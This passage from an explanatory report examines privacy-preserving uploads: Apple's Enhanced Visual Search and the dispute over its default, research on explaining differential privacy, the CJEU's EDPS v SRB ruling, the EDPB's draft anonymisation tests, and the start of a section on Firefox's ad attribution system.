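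Apple's post also doesn't explain how the total privacy loss stays at 0.8 for someone who keeps photographing landmarks for years. Asi and colleagues prove their guarantee for one batch, and the losses from separate batches add up. With ε set to 0.1, as they have it, a phone would reach 0.8 after eight batches.

These guarantees assume that Apple can't tell which queries come from the same phone. The phone therefore creates new encryption keys for every query, since the server could otherwise recognise the phone by its keys. For the same reason, the relay must be independent. If its operator told Apple where each query came from, Apple could list the shards that a particular phone had asked about, with few or no decoys among them, though it still couldn't read the embeddings. Asi and colleagues consider such cooperation unlikely because relay operators serve many customers and would lose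 business if they betrayed users' trust.

### The dispute over the default

Enhanced Visual Search is believed to have arrived with iOS 18.1 and macOS 15.1 on 28 October 2024, according to a report in The Register excerpted in beSpacific's *Apple auto-opts everyone into having their photos analyzed by AI for landmarks*. Apple turned the feature on by default and didn't mention it by name in the release notes. On 28 December, the software developer Jeff Johnson wrote that he had come across the setting while looking through the apps on his iPhone, and complained that Apple had made the choice "silently, without my consent".

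The cryptographer Matthew Green had also found the setting already on, while on a vacation where he had taken about 400 photos of recognisable places. He said he would have liked to study the design first and work out how much it leaks. Becker reports in *No opt-in* that Green wanted Apple to let outside researchers check its privacy promises before turning on such a feature for everyone.

Other critics pointed out that people might turn the feature off too late, because the phone can look up photos in the background before its owner has ever searched for a landmark. Tsai (2025), in *Privacy of Photos.app's Enhanced Visual Search*, a roundup of the debate, argues that people can't effectively opt out of uploads that start before they use the feature. The lookups apparently also cover photos people chose not to store in Apple's cloud. According to Becker, turning the feature off affects only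 photos taken afterwards, because the phone has already analysed the existing library. If Apple stores none of the queries, as it says, it has nothing to delete, but people still can't take back queries their phones have already sent.

The setting's wording was easy to misread. 9to5Mac reported that it allowed the phone to "privately match places in your photos with a global index maintained by Apple". An owner could read this without realising that the phone sends anything to Apple, or could assume that it sends the location of each photo. 9to5Mac's *How Enhanced Visual Search on iPhone upgrades the Photos app* mentions headlines that made the second claim. One writer whom Tsai quotes said the app had labelled several of his photos of London as San Francisco, Montreal or Shanghai, and he took these mistakes as evidence against that claim.

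Apple's support page explains how the design protects people, but not why Apple turned the feature on without asking. Apple says that the encryption, decoys and relay prevent it from learning what is in anyone's photos, and that people can turn the feature off at any time. According to 9to5Mac, Apple says the switch is mainly for places where mobile data is limited, which implies that Apple does not see privacy as a strong reason to turn the feature off.

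### Whether strong encryption makes consent unnecessary

Johnson presumed that Apple had turned the feature on by default because it thought its protections were good enough to make consent unnecessary. A reader who commented on Tsai's roundup defended that view, arguing that if the feature works as Apple describes, Apple receives nothing that identifies anyone and doesn't need permission. The reader added that people already complain about how many permission requests their computers show them, and that many will never discover a feature that is off by default. Even so, the reader thought that the feature should have been opt-in and that Apple had explained it badly.

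Johnson replied that privacy consists of both secrecy and ownership, and that ownership means people decide what happens to their data even if nobody can read it. He had no interest in searching his photos for landmarks, so for him no benefit outweighed even a tiny risk. In his view, no technology can replace consent, however good it is.

The defenders are largely right about disclosure. By Apple's figures, the queries reveal very little, and most people who object to strangers looking at their photos have no reason to worry about this feature. But that depends on the relay staying independent and the software having no serious bugs, and Johnson was right that users had no practical way to check either. His claim that consent is always necessary is harder to accept as a general rule, since phones constantly send small requests without asking, for example to check for software updates. It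 is more convincing for photos, which are far more personal than a software version number.

In Pixel Envy's *Apple Photos' 'Enhanced Visual Search' Matches Possible Landmarks Remotely*, Nick Heer argues that Apple built the feature responsibly in nearly every way, but that people can't easily trust it because Apple explained it poorly and turned it on by default.

Apple could have asked for permission the first time someone searched for a landmark. People who never search for one would then never be asked. The first search would be delayed, because the phone would have to look up the whole photo library before it could answer.

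A technical argument also supports the default, though Apple doesn't make it. If a tenth as many phones took part, each would need to send ten times as many decoys to keep the same protection with the same number of shards. Asking for consent would therefore increase the number of decoys that the phones of people who agreed have to send.

Some critics worried about how governments might use the feature. In one scenario that Tsai quotes, a government orders Apple to add other images, such as a banned symbol, to the landmark list and to mark any match so that the phone alerts the police. Homomorphic encryption wouldn't prevent this, because the phone decrypts the answer and its software can then act on it. Turning the feature off wouldn't necessarily prevent it either because, as another reader noted, a government with that much power over Apple could order it to search photos on the phone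 without letting users turn the search off.

Apple doesn't appear to have changed the default. Its *Photos & Privacy* notice, dated 12 December 2025, still describes only how to turn the feature off. The support page is clearer than the wording Johnson found because it states that the phone sends an encrypted embedding to Apple's servers.

Apple requires people to opt in to the noisy polls and to training on Siri recordings, which help it improve its products. Apple doesn't ask permission for Enhanced Visual Search, which gives its result to the phone's owner, although the phone sends data computed from private photos. Whether European law allows this depends partly on how it treats encrypted data and on the rule about reading information from people's devices, which later sections examine.

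### What people care about when they share data

People often keep a default setting because they haven't noticed it or don't want to spend time on it. The number of phones with Enhanced Visual Search turned on is therefore weak evidence of how many owners want it. A permission screen would provide better evidence, but only if people understood the question.

Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021), in *I need a better description*, studied how people respond to differential privacy, which Apple mentions in its notice about Photos. They surveyed 2,424 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. Half the respondents imagined that a friend had asked them to share their salary with a campaign for pay transparency, and the other half that their doctor had asked them to share their medical records with a research charity.

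In the first survey, 1,216 people chose which possible disclosures they would want to understand better before deciding whether to share their data. For each disclosure they chose, the researchers told them, at random, that the risk was zero, about the same as the risk of someone breaking into their bank account in the next year, or higher than that, and then asked whether they would share the data.

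| Who might learn the person's data | Respondents who wanted to know more | Odds of sharing if told "no risk", compared with "higher risk" |
|---|---|---|
| Other organisations that receive the data | 60.3% | 2.0 times |
| The organisation collecting it | 55.3% | 1.6 times |
| Hackers | 52.1% | 3.0 times |
| A data analyst at the organisation | 43.5% | No clear effect |
| People who see published charts | 40.8% | No clear effect |
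| Police with a court order | 39.8% | 2.1 times |

People were also more willing to share their data when the risk of it reaching hackers was moderate rather than high. When the risk was disclosure to the police or other organisations, only removing it entirely made a clear difference. Cummings and colleagues suspect that people judge these cases differently because a hack is an accident, while handing data to the police or another organisation is a choice. That would fit Johnson's argument, since it suggests that people care about who decides as well as how likely disclosure is.

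Noise added on the device generally protects people against all six disclosures, but noise added only to published results protects them against one, disclosure through charts. That was among the disclosures that worried respondents least, and removing the risk had no clear effect on their decisions.

### Descriptions that misled and explanations that helped

The second survey tested how companies, government agencies, journalists and researchers describe differential privacy. Cummings and colleagues collected 76 descriptions, sorted them into six themes and wrote a typical example of each:

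| Theme | What respondents read |
|---|---|
| Praise | It is the gold standard and the strongest guarantee available |
| Technique | It adds statistical noise without changing the conclusions much |
| Usefulness | Analysts can learn from large amounts of data without compromising anyone's privacy |
| Trust | Companies such as Apple and Uber use it |
| Risk | People run almost no risk by joining the dataset |
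| Technical detail | Adding or removing one item doesn't substantially affect any analysis |

Each respondent read one of these, except for a control group, which wasn't told that the data had any protection. None of the six descriptions made people more willing to share their data, but they did raise people's expectations that their data would be safe from particular disclosures, which varied by description. Cummings and colleagues think willingness didn't rise because people rarely happened to see a description that addressed their own concerns. For example, a sentence about statistical noise does little to help someone who is worried about hackers.

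The raised expectations could also be wrong, because none of the descriptions makes clear where the noise is added. A person might conclude that hackers can't get at their medical records, which is true if the system adds noise on the phone but not if it stores the true records. The promise of "almost no risk" also leaves out ε. It would be reasonable at an ε of 0.1 but misleading at 13.69, the value Google reported for one of its keyboard models.

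An earlier experiment by Xiong and colleagues, which Cummings and colleagues discuss, had a more encouraging result. People who were promised differential privacy became more willing to share data with a health app, especially sensitive data such as their income or substance use. But unlike phone companies showing users a settings screen, the experimenters tested whether people had understood the description, showed it again to anyone who had not, and excluded those who failed a second time. The two results are compatible if differential privacy reassures people who understand it and if most people don't understand it from a one-sentence description.

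Both surveys by Cummings and colleagues asked about imaginary situations, and people may act differently with their own data. The respondents were also probably more comfortable with technology than the general public. Earlier research found that Mechanical Turk workers' attitudes to privacy resemble those of Americans aged 18 to 50 with some college education, but not those of older or less educated people.

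Some of the same researchers later tested better explanations. *What Are the Chances?* (Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues, 2023) focuses on explaining ε and argues that people need to know what it implies, because a company could otherwise advertise protection that is practically meaningless. According to Nanayakkara's 2023 slides on this research, the main findings are that explaining ε helped people understand the risk and feel they had enough information to decide, and that people responded to changes in its value. This is evidence against the common assumption that ε is too technical for ordinary people to use.

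The slides also cover a companion study on where the noise is added. Privacy labels, which set out who can get which information, improved people's understanding of where their data would go. Adding text about how the process works increased their trust. These effects are separate, so a notice that lists impressive techniques may make people trust a system without helping them understand what it discloses.

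Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons Learned in Communicating Differential Privacy to Data Subjects*, recommend stating the implications of differential privacy explicitly and concretely. Apple's notice about Photos does this only in part. It names homomorphic encryption, differential privacy and an OHTTP relay, which few people will recognise, and says that these prevent Apple from learning about the information in a person's photos, but it doesn't say what the relay's operator, a hacker or the police could get. The support page is more useful. It says that Apple doesn't store the query and that the decryption keys stay on the phone, so a reader can work out that hacking Apple or serving it with a court order would reveal little.

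*Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) proposes different explanations of the guarantee for technical and non-technical readers. One is that, with high probability, seeing the result changes a knowledgeable attacker's belief about whether someone's data is in the dataset by at most a fixed amount. This is more accurate than "almost no risk", but it doesn't give the amount. For Enhanced Visual Search, Apple could say that someone watching the queries, who thought there was a 50% chance that your library contained a certain kind of landmark, could become at most 69% sure. This leaves out δ, but most people could probably compare it with the same sentence for another app.

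A standard label would make such comparisons easier. The experts interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025) agreed that a label for differential privacy should include ε, δ and other measures of privacy loss, such as the ρ that Google uses. One called ε "a Rosetta Stone" for comparing different kinds of differential privacy. These numbers would be useful to researchers and regulators, but an iPhone owner could learn little about Enhanced Visual Search from them alone, because they measure only how well the decoys hide the shard numbers. The photo's embedding is protected by encryption instead, and the ε of 0.8 means little if Apple and the relay's operator share what they know.

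## The European test for anonymous data, applied to uploads

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, so a company that collects uploads has a strong reason to argue that they are anonymous. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) confirmed that the same data can be anonymous for one organisation but not for another. The case concerned written comments from a failed bank's shareholders, but its reasoning also applies to data from phones. The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation, adopted in July 2026, turn that reasoning into a test that companies can use.

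### The shareholders' comments

In June 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, wrote down or converted the holdings of Banco Popular Español's shareholders and some of its creditors. It then had to decide whether to compensate them. The consultancy Deloitte assessed for the SRB whether they would have done better in an ordinary insolvency, and the SRB invited the affected shareholders and creditors to comment.

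People first had to prove who they were and what they had owned, and later answered seven questions in an online form. The SRB kept the answers apart from the identity documents and gave each comment a random 33-digit code. It received 23,822 comments from 2,855 people, removed the duplicates, sorted the rest and sent Deloitte the 1,104 that concerned its valuation. Deloitte received the codes too, but only the SRB could use them to look up the authors. The SRB wanted the codes so that it could prove in court, if necessary, that it had considered every comment.

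Some shareholders and creditors complained that the SRB's privacy statement hadn't mentioned Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's institutions, agreed. It considered the comments pseudonymised and therefore still personal data, which meant the SRB should have named Deloitte as a recipient. The SRB replied that the comments were anonymous to Deloitte because Deloitte had no way to find out who wrote them.

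The General Court, the EU's lower court, sided with the SRB in April 2023. It held that the EDPS should have examined the content, purpose and effect of the comments before concluding that they related to their authors, and should have asked whether Deloitte could identify those authors. The EDPS appealed with the EDPB's support, and the European Commission supported the SRB.

### What the Court decided

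In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (*EDPS v SRB*, 2025), the CJEU overturned the lower court's ruling but agreed with each side in part. The EDPS won on whether the comments related to the people who wrote them. The court held that a personal opinion is necessarily closely linked to the person who holds it, so the EDPS did not need to examine the purpose or effect of each comment.

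The Court held that pseudonymised data can be anonymous for a recipient such as Deloitte if the recipient cannot undo the safeguards and the safeguards actually prevent it from identifying anyone, including by cross-checking the data against other information. The Court thus rejected the EDPS's argument that pseudonymised data is always personal as long as somebody holds the key. The comments remained personal for the SRB, which held the key.

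The CJEU agreed with the EDPS about the privacy statement. An organisation that collects personal data has to name the recipients at the time of collection, partly so that people can decide whether to hand over their data. The court therefore assessed this duty from the SRB's perspective, so it did not matter whether Deloitte could later identify anyone. A keyboard company that collects updates it can trace to people has to tell those people about an outside firm that will analyse the updates, even if it first removes everything the firm could use to identify them.

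The Court also said that if a company gives seemingly anonymous data to someone who can reasonably link it to people, the data is personal for that recipient and, indirectly, for the company too. A company that can't trace its noisy votes to people would therefore have to reassess whether they are personal data before sharing them with an advertising firm that could.

The case arose under the data-protection regulation for EU institutions, but the Court interprets that regulation's definition of personal data in the same way as the GDPR's. The Court sent the case back to the General Court to settle a remaining procedural complaint. LaCasse reports in *SRB pseudonymization case withdrawn from EU General Court* that the parties then withdrew the case, which ended on 19 December 2025. No court decided whether Deloitte could in fact identify the authors. An EDPS official told LaCasse that the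 CJEU's judgment remains "fully valid and binding".

Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*, calls the outcome a Pyrrhic victory for the EDPS and the EDPB because they won the appeal but the Court rejected their argument that pseudonymised data is always personal. However, Stalla-Bourdillon (2025), in *Between Nuance and Caution*, concludes from the judgment that whoever claims data is anonymous seems to bear the burden of showing it.

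### The EDPB's two questions

The EDPB published its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* ten months after the judgment and took comments until 30 October 2026. The law firm Freshfields expects the final version to be much the same in substance (*Anonymous or not*, 2026).

Under the draft, data is anonymous if it does not relate to a person, or if the person it relates to is neither identified nor identifiable.

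Information can relate to someone through its content, its purpose or its effect. A medical record does so through its content. The location of a taxi is mainly information about a car, but it relates to the driver if the taxi company can use it to check when the driver takes a break. Totals can also relate to people if someone can use them to work out facts about an individual.

Identifying a person means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, which doesn't require a name. In one of the EDPB's examples, several websites send an advertising company records of the pages people visit, labelled with codes derived from the characteristics of their devices. The company never learns who these people are, but they are identifiable to it because it can recognise them and choose their adverts. A company that could recognise the same phone across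 polls would be in a similar position, even if it never learned the owner's name.

### How likely identification has to be

For data to be anonymous, the chance of identifying a person must be insignificant in practice, though it doesn't have to be zero. Under the CJEU's case law, the chance is insignificant if identifying the person is impossible in practice, takes disproportionate time, money and work, or is against the law. The EDPB adds that companies should consider the properties of the data, who can access it, what other information is available, and how technology is likely to develop.

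The means of re-identification that count range from a web search to complex analysis, and include other people's help. If a business partner can't re-identify anyone itself but could easily hire a specialist who can, the specialist's technique counts as one of the partner's means. The EDPB also advises companies not to rely on a recipient's lack of motive, because motives change and people sometimes identify others by accident.

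Illegal methods of identifying people are harder to assess. The EDPB generally assumes that people obey the law, unless there is evidence of a concrete risk that they won't. In its example, a media company shares data with a public authority, while the company's own poorly secured server holds the information needed to identify people. The data is anonymous for the authority, which respects the law, but not for foreign hackers who could intercept it and also break into the server. By the same logic, a company that keeps a badly protected log of network addresses weakens its claim that the votes it collects are anonymous.

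A contract that forbids re-identification carries less weight than a law because the parties can change or ignore it, so it can only supplement technical measures. A relay operator's written promise not to share addresses is useful evidence, but isn't enough by itself.

The EDPB expects AI agents to further reduce the time and cost of re-identification, especially where it requires gathering scattered public information. This matters most for uploads from which an attacker can recover text. Once an agent can trace a sentence to its writer quickly and at little expense, re-identification no longer takes disproportionate effort, and anonymous data can become personal again even if nobody changes it. The EDPB therefore recommends that companies reassess their data periodically.

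### Three criteria and two ways to apply them

The EDPB sets out three criteria for cases that aren't obvious. The wording of the No Linkage criterion here follows the summary in Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

| Criterion | What the data must not allow | An upload that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | Finding a combination of values that belongs to only one person | A series of votes from one phone that no other phone matches |
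| No Linkage | Matching a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to the same person's record in another dataset | A model update that reveals a sentence its writer also posted online |
| No Inference | Drawing a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person | A total that reveals one participant's answer |

A record here means everything in the data that someone knows to be about the same person. Ten votes that a company can't connect are ten small records. If the company learns that they came from one phone, they become a single large record, which is much more likely to be unique.

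The No Inference rule needs the most explanation, because almost any useful statistic tells us something about individuals. If we know that green is a popular colour, we might guess that a man called Connor likes it. That guess is personal data about Connor, but the statement that green is popular isn't, because the guess relies on what people in general like and not on anything Connor said. A conclusion breaks the rule only if it concerns one identifiable person, could affect that person's rights or interests, and depends on the data in question.

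Publishing a total can break anonymity if someone can combine it with other figures. The EDPB imagines a company that publishes the combined salary of its engineers, €550,000. An internal report shows that there are six engineers and that five of them earn €480,000 between them. Anyone who has both figures can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. Learning that somebody is in a dataset can also break anonymity, for instance if everyone in it belongs to the same club.

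Data that meets all three criteria is anonymous. Data that fails one may still be anonymous, but the company has to investigate further. A unique record, for example, doesn't always let anyone work out whom it describes or treat that person differently.

Companies can apply the criteria in two ways. Under the contextual approach, they consider what each party could realistically do with the data. This is the legal standard, but a company may wrongly conclude that data is anonymous because it overlooked something a recipient knows. Under the simplified approach, companies ignore the differences between parties and ask whether identification is possible given all the information and resources that any of them might have. This is easier and safer, but may lead a company to treat anonymous data as personal. The EDPB suggests companies start with the simplified approach and turn to the contextual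 one if they find a problem.

### The with-and-without test and differential privacy

The EDPB explains in footnote 43 of the draft how to check whether a conclusion about someone depends on that person's data. Let D be the original dataset, D′ a copy without any data about John Smith, and A the anonymisation process. The test compares what can be inferred about him from A(D) and from A(D′). If the inference works equally well with both, it comes from the population at large and not from his data.

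Differential privacy rests on almost the same comparison. Under both tests, a company may learn that green is popular, but the result fails if it reveals John Smith's own answer.

Differential privacy also avoids two problems with the EDPB's check. First, a company needs the original data to run the comparison, but companies use noisy votes so that they don't have to collect it. Second, random noise would make A(D) and A(D′) differ even if John Smith had no influence. With differential privacy, a company can prove in advance how far one person's data could shift the odds of a given output.

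The footnote doesn't mention differential privacy, so this comparison is an interpretation. The most obvious difference is that the EDPB sets no numerical threshold. It looks for a significant change in what an observer believes, one "on which an action could turn". Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that John Smith's phone contains a certain phrase, then sees a noisy total from 10,000 phones. The total can raise the observer's estimate to at most 52.5% if ε is 0.1, 73.1% if ε is 1, and 98.2% if ε is 4. A change from 50% to 52.5% seems unlikely to make anyone treat John Smith differently, so a small ε is strong evidence that a total is anonymous. A large ε is weak evidence either way, because the limit describes the worst case and a real observer may learn much less.

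An exact total can pass the EDPB's test without satisfying differential privacy. If a company announces that exactly 3,000 of the 10,000 phones contain the phrase, an observer who knows the answers from the other 9,999 can work out John Smith's. Differential privacy has to protect him against that observer. Under the contextual approach, the company can consider whether such an observer is likely to exist, which is usually not the case.

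Conversely, a vote can satisfy differential privacy and still be personal data. If John Smith's phone sends a noisy vote and the company stores it under his account name, he is identified. Anything the company infers from the vote depends on him, because without his data he would have sent no vote. The noise limits what the vote reveals about his emails, but it doesn't hide whose vote it is. A company might argue that at a tiny ε the vote contains too little information to relate to him, but removing his name would be safer than relying on that argument.

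The two tests also remove different data. The EDPB's comparison leaves out all data about John Smith, while a typical differential privacy guarantee for uploads leaves out only the data from one phone. His friends' phones may contain emails about his illness. If ten of them do, a guarantee with an ε of 0.5 per phone allows a total ε of 5, and a 50% estimate that he is ill could rise to 99.3%. A company that relies on differential privacy to show that its data is anonymous would need to consider people who never took part but are mentioned in participants' data.

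### Relays, aggregators and companies that never see the data

The EDPB judges a processor's data from the controller's position, so whether data are personal for a recipient depends on whom the recipient works for. When an online shop sends customer records to an agency for analysis, the records are personal data for the agency as long as the shop can identify the customers. When a hospital sends patient records to a research institute that decides for itself what to do with them, the institute isn't working for the hospital, so the test is whether the institute can identify the patients.

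A server that adds up uploads on a company's instructions fits the description of a processor, and so does a relay that forwards uploads for a company. The relay has to be independent of the company to protect people, but a processor is supposed to follow the company's instructions. If the company could tell the relay's operator to log internet addresses and hand them over, it would have a realistic way to identify people. In *Breyer*, an earlier case about internet addresses, the CJEU treated the addresses as personal data for a website operator because the operator had legal means of getting the information needed to identify visitors from somebody else.

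A company can strengthen its position by using a relay that deletes addresses immediately and mixes uploads before forwarding them, because the operator then has nothing to hand over if instructed to. The company could still ask the operator to start keeping records, so it also helps if the operator has commercial reasons to refuse. The EDPB doesn't discuss relays in these terms, and regulators could reasonably disagree about how independent an operator has to be.

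Separating the data inside one company achieves less. The SRB staff who read the comments couldn't look up who had written them either, yet the comments remained personal data for the SRB. If one Apple team received network addresses and another counted votes, the votes would also be personal data for Apple as long as the company could link them to the addresses.

In *Wirtschaftsakademie*, which the EDPB cites on responsibility without access to the data, the CJEU held that an educational company with a Facebook page was jointly responsible for the processing of visitors' data, although it had access only to statistics. A company that polls phones has much more influence over the processing, because it writes the software that reads the emails.

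The comparison isn't perfect, because Facebook held the visitors' data and shared the responsibility, whereas in a phone poll nobody except the owner may have the emails. A company could also argue that it isn't a controller, because the EDPB describes a controller as someone for whom the information is personal data, and emails the company can't read are not personal data for it. The better reading is probably that the company is the controller of what its software does on the phone. Otherwise, it could have software search everybody's emails for any purpose, and nobody would be responsible as long as the answers came back anonymous.

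### How the test applies to each upload

The table gives the most plausible result for each kind of upload. These results are interpretations of the draft, not decisions by the EDPB or a court. They also apply to any server that processes the uploads for the company.

| Upload | Likely status for the company | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy vote | Anonymous if nobody can trace it or connect it with other votes from the same phone | How the company handles addresses and identifiers |
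| Single model update | Personal if the company or its server can read it, especially if it comes from text | Whether masks prevent anyone from reading it |
| Noised sum of updates | Anonymous if the noise hides every participant | The number of participants and the amount of noise |
| Encrypted query | The encrypted part is anonymous, but a network address makes the query personal | Who has the key, and whether the relay is independent |

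Even if a relay operator can't read the uploads, its records are personal data while it has them, because they link someone at a particular address to the use of a particular service. If the operator is a processor for the company, the company is responsible for a list of addresses that it is not supposed to see.

A noisy vote relates to the phone's owner, because the phone computes it from the owner's emails or other data. Even a false vote relates to the owner, since a recipient can't tell that it is false and may act on it. Whether the vote is anonymous therefore depends on whether anyone can identify the owner.

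In the earlier example of 100,000 phones voting on synthetic emails, even an email that no phone chose gets about 650 votes, so no vote is unique. A vote also doesn't normally appear in any other dataset. The EDPB considers No Linkage likely to be met when answers to an opinion survey contain no demographic details, and a single vote without identifiers is similar. Such a vote is probably anonymous for a company that can't find out which phone sent it.

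That changes if the company can connect a phone's votes over time, because two dozen truthful answers to unrelated questions could single out one phone among millions. It also changes if the votes arrive with network addresses. A company that deletes the addresses on arrival, as Apple said it did in 2017, first receives personal data and then anonymises it, and the GDPR applies until it has done so. If an independent relay removes the addresses, the company may never hold personal data.

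The EDPB says re-identification is easier when data contains a lot of information about each person and is highly detailed. A single model update with millions of precise numbers has both features. Two phones would hardly ever send the same update, so it almost certainly fails No Record Isolation.

A unique list of numbers may not allow anyone to identify its sender. But attackers have recovered whole sentences from updates to language models, and sentences often reveal who wrote them. A company that can read such updates should treat them as personal data, and so should the operator of a server that adds them up for the company. The case for this is weaker for some modern image models, because researchers recovered little or nothing from their updates. A company would need to test its own model before relying on those results.

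Secure aggregation helps the company considerably. A server that can't remove the masks is in a similar position to Deloitte, except that the phones, not another organisation, hold the secrets. But the company also chooses the model sent to the phones, and a dishonest company could choose one that exposes an individual's update. Reading people's messages that way would normally be illegal, and the EDPB starts by assuming that companies obey the law. The EDPB is also cautious about relying on motives, though, so a company would be wise not to depend on that assumption alone. It could, for example, let outsiders check that every phone receives the same model.

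**A noised sum** most clearly fits the EDPB's idea of anonymous data, since it contains no individual records. It can still fail No Inference if one person stands out. The EDPB treats a dataset as anonymous only if the protection works for everybody in it, so a total that exposes one person out of 6,500 isn't anonymous. Unusual participants' data is the easiest to recover from an average. Clipping and noise address this by limiting the most unusual participant's influence as much as anyone else's.

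Noise that hides one person's data distorts a total less when more people contribute to it. In the engineers' example, random noise of about €100,000 would largely hide the sixth engineer's €70,000 salary, but it would also make the €550,000 total almost useless. For 6,500 engineers with the same average salary, the total would be about €596 million, and the same noise would change it by less than 0.02%.

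Noise supports a claim of anonymity only if there is enough of it. Google reported an ε of 13.69 for one keyboard model, and a mathematical guarantee at that level is too weak to show that identification is unlikely. The sum could still be anonymous under the contextual approach, but Google would need other evidence, such as tests in which realistic attacks failed. If the server itself adds the noise after receiving readable updates, the noisy sum may be anonymous, but the updates it received were personal data.

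**An encrypted query.** Encryption is reversible, so an encrypted query is anonymous only if no one with access to it could realistically decrypt it, even if they don't have the key today. In Apple's landmark search, the key stays on the phone and breaking the encryption would take about 2¹²⁸ steps, so the encrypted embedding is probably anonymous for Apple. Apple's position is better than Deloitte's in one respect, because only the photo's owner has a key.

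Apple can read the shard number, so it needs a separate assessment. If Apple could connect the number to a network address, the query would be personal data even though Apple could not see the embedding. With an independent relay and enough decoys, Apple can learn from the number only that some phone may have asked about a certain group of landmarks.

Future technology could affect the result of the test if someone stores the queries. Participants at an EDPB event asked for guidance on encryption that resists quantum computers, according to the EDPB's *Report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation of 12 December 2025* (2026). Apple says its encryption resists quantum computers and that the company doesn't keep the queries.

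Google's new system for Gboard also encrypts what phones send, but the legal result is different. Although Google's staff may be unable to read the text, a program that Google wrote decrypts it inside the protected hardware and uses it for Google's purposes, so it is difficult to argue that Google isn't processing personal data. Most participants at the EDPB's event considered protected hardware and other privacy-enhancing tools useful, but agreed that these don't by themselves take personal data outside data-protection law.

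### Anonymising needs its own legal basis

A company needs a legal basis for producing its uploads even if they are perfectly anonymous. Under the draft, if anonymising is part of the same activity as the earlier processing and serves the same purpose, the company can presume that the earlier basis covers it. This presumption is unlikely to cover phone polls, which use people's emails for a new purpose, so the company would probably need a separate basis.

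To process sensitive data, the company also needs one of the exceptions in Article 9. The EDPB cites a CJEU judgment under which all of a mixed dataset counts as sensitive if the company can't process the sensitive parts separately. Almost any inbox contains a message from a doctor or a church. If the company is the controller of what happens on the phone, software that samples recent emails may therefore need explicit consent, even if the resulting vote is harmless. A general analytics switch probably isn't enough, particularly if its description doesn't mention email.

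Companies also have to explain what they do with personal data. They should state clearly that they use it to produce anonymous data, and they shouldn't call data "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people are still identifiable. A company that tells people only that it receives nothing identifying anyone could be right about the upload and still fall short, because it hasn't told them that emails are read first.

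If a company relies on legitimate interest, the EDPB counts immediate anonymisation, together with deletion of the original data, in the company's favour when weighing its interests against people's rights. On a phone, the originals are the owner's emails and photos, which should not be deleted. The closest equivalent would be for the software to delete its own copies and any computed embeddings as soon as it has sent the vote.

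### Criticism from both sides

Privacy advocates worry that companies will use relative anonymity to avoid data-protection law. The EDPB warned the CJEU that pseudonymised data could escape the rules when it moves to another organisation, which might then share it, publish it or send it abroad without restrictions. EDRi, a digital rights network, argues in *When data relate to us* (2025) that data should stay protected when it is passed on. It reads the CJEU's judgment as confirming that pseudonymised data remains personal because re-identification is possible.

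That reading is hard to reconcile with the judgment, in which the CJEU held that such data isn't personal in every case and for everyone. *Context Is Not a Loophole*, a blog post on the draft guidelines, calls the response from much of civil society "politically understandable, but legally poor". But the advocates' underlying concern is reasonable, because data about people can harm them even if the company that holds it doesn't know their names. The EDPB meets part of this concern by counting people as identifiable if a company can single them out and treat them differently.

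Stalla-Bourdillon points out that the Court considered what Deloitte could do with the comments but not what would happen if somebody stole them from Deloitte. The EDPB's draft fills this gap by including hackers and rogue employees among the people who might identify someone. At the December event, several participants wanted to exclude illegal attacks from the assessment, and others replied that nobody can ignore hackers.

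Critics on the business side accept the relative approach but find the draft too demanding. *Anonymisation After SRB*, from the same blog, considers the draft legally sound but difficult to use in practice. The draft's list of possible attackers includes journalists, intelligence agencies and criminals, and a small company may not know which to take seriously. The blog also argues that the EDPB gives too little weight to contracts, audits and controlled access, and doesn't say how often companies must reassess their data. Stephenson Harwood, a law firm, similarly finds the draft stricter than many organisations' practice, especially on processors and contracts.

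IAB Europe, which represents the advertising industry, had already objected to an earlier EDPB draft. Its *Response to the EDPB public consultation on Guidelines 1/2025 on Pseudonymisation* (2025) said the draft set a very high bar for pseudonymisation and seemed to confuse it with anonymisation. That draft dealt with a different question, but the objection reflects the same fear that companies will gain little from protecting data well.

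This fear has some basis in how the law treats processors. *Anonymisation After SRB* points out that a service provider that can't identify anyone often still has a processor's full duties, so investing in privacy technology may not reduce its legal burden. The blog would keep the rule, which prevents companies from avoiding the GDPR by outsourcing, but proposes lighter duties for providers that can't identify people.

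Under this rule, data is personal for a processor only if it is personal for the company that hired it. In *EDPS v SRB*, the SRB held the key linking each comment to its author. A company that collects untraceable votes or encrypted queries through an independent relay has no such key, so the uploads can be anonymous for both the company and its servers. The rule mostly affects companies that could identify people but have hired a processor that can't.

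## Firefox's ad measurement and consent to reading a device

In July 2024, Mozilla released version 128 of its Firefox browser with a system called Privacy-Preserving Attribution (PPA) turned on by default. PPA let websites measure whether their advertisements worked, and Mozilla had designed it so that nobody would receive information about an individual. PPA trained no model, but like Apple's polls and Google's keyboard training, it raised the question of whether a company may turn on an upload without asking users when the result is useful only in aggregate.

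### How the measurement was meant to work

Attribution means finding out how many people saw an ad and later did something the advertiser wanted, such as buying the product. Advertisers usually do this by tracking people from one website to another. Mozilla wanted the browser to do the matching instead. The help page Mozilla's *Privacy-Preserving Attribution* describes four steps:

1. A website that shows an ad asks Firefox to store a short record of it, including the name of the advertiser's site.
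2. If the same person later buys something on the advertiser's site, that site asks Firefox for a report and specifies which ads it wants to know about.
3. Firefox checks its records and writes the report. It doesn't show the report to the site but encrypts it and sends it to an aggregation service.
4. The service combines many reports and periodically sends the advertiser the totals, with noise added.

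Mozilla's blog post *Privacy-Preserving Attribution* (August 2024) explains that Mozilla and the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG) were to run the aggregation service. ISRG, which also runs the website-security project Let's Encrypt, would take part through its Divvi Up project. Firefox would split each report into two pieces and send one to each organisation.

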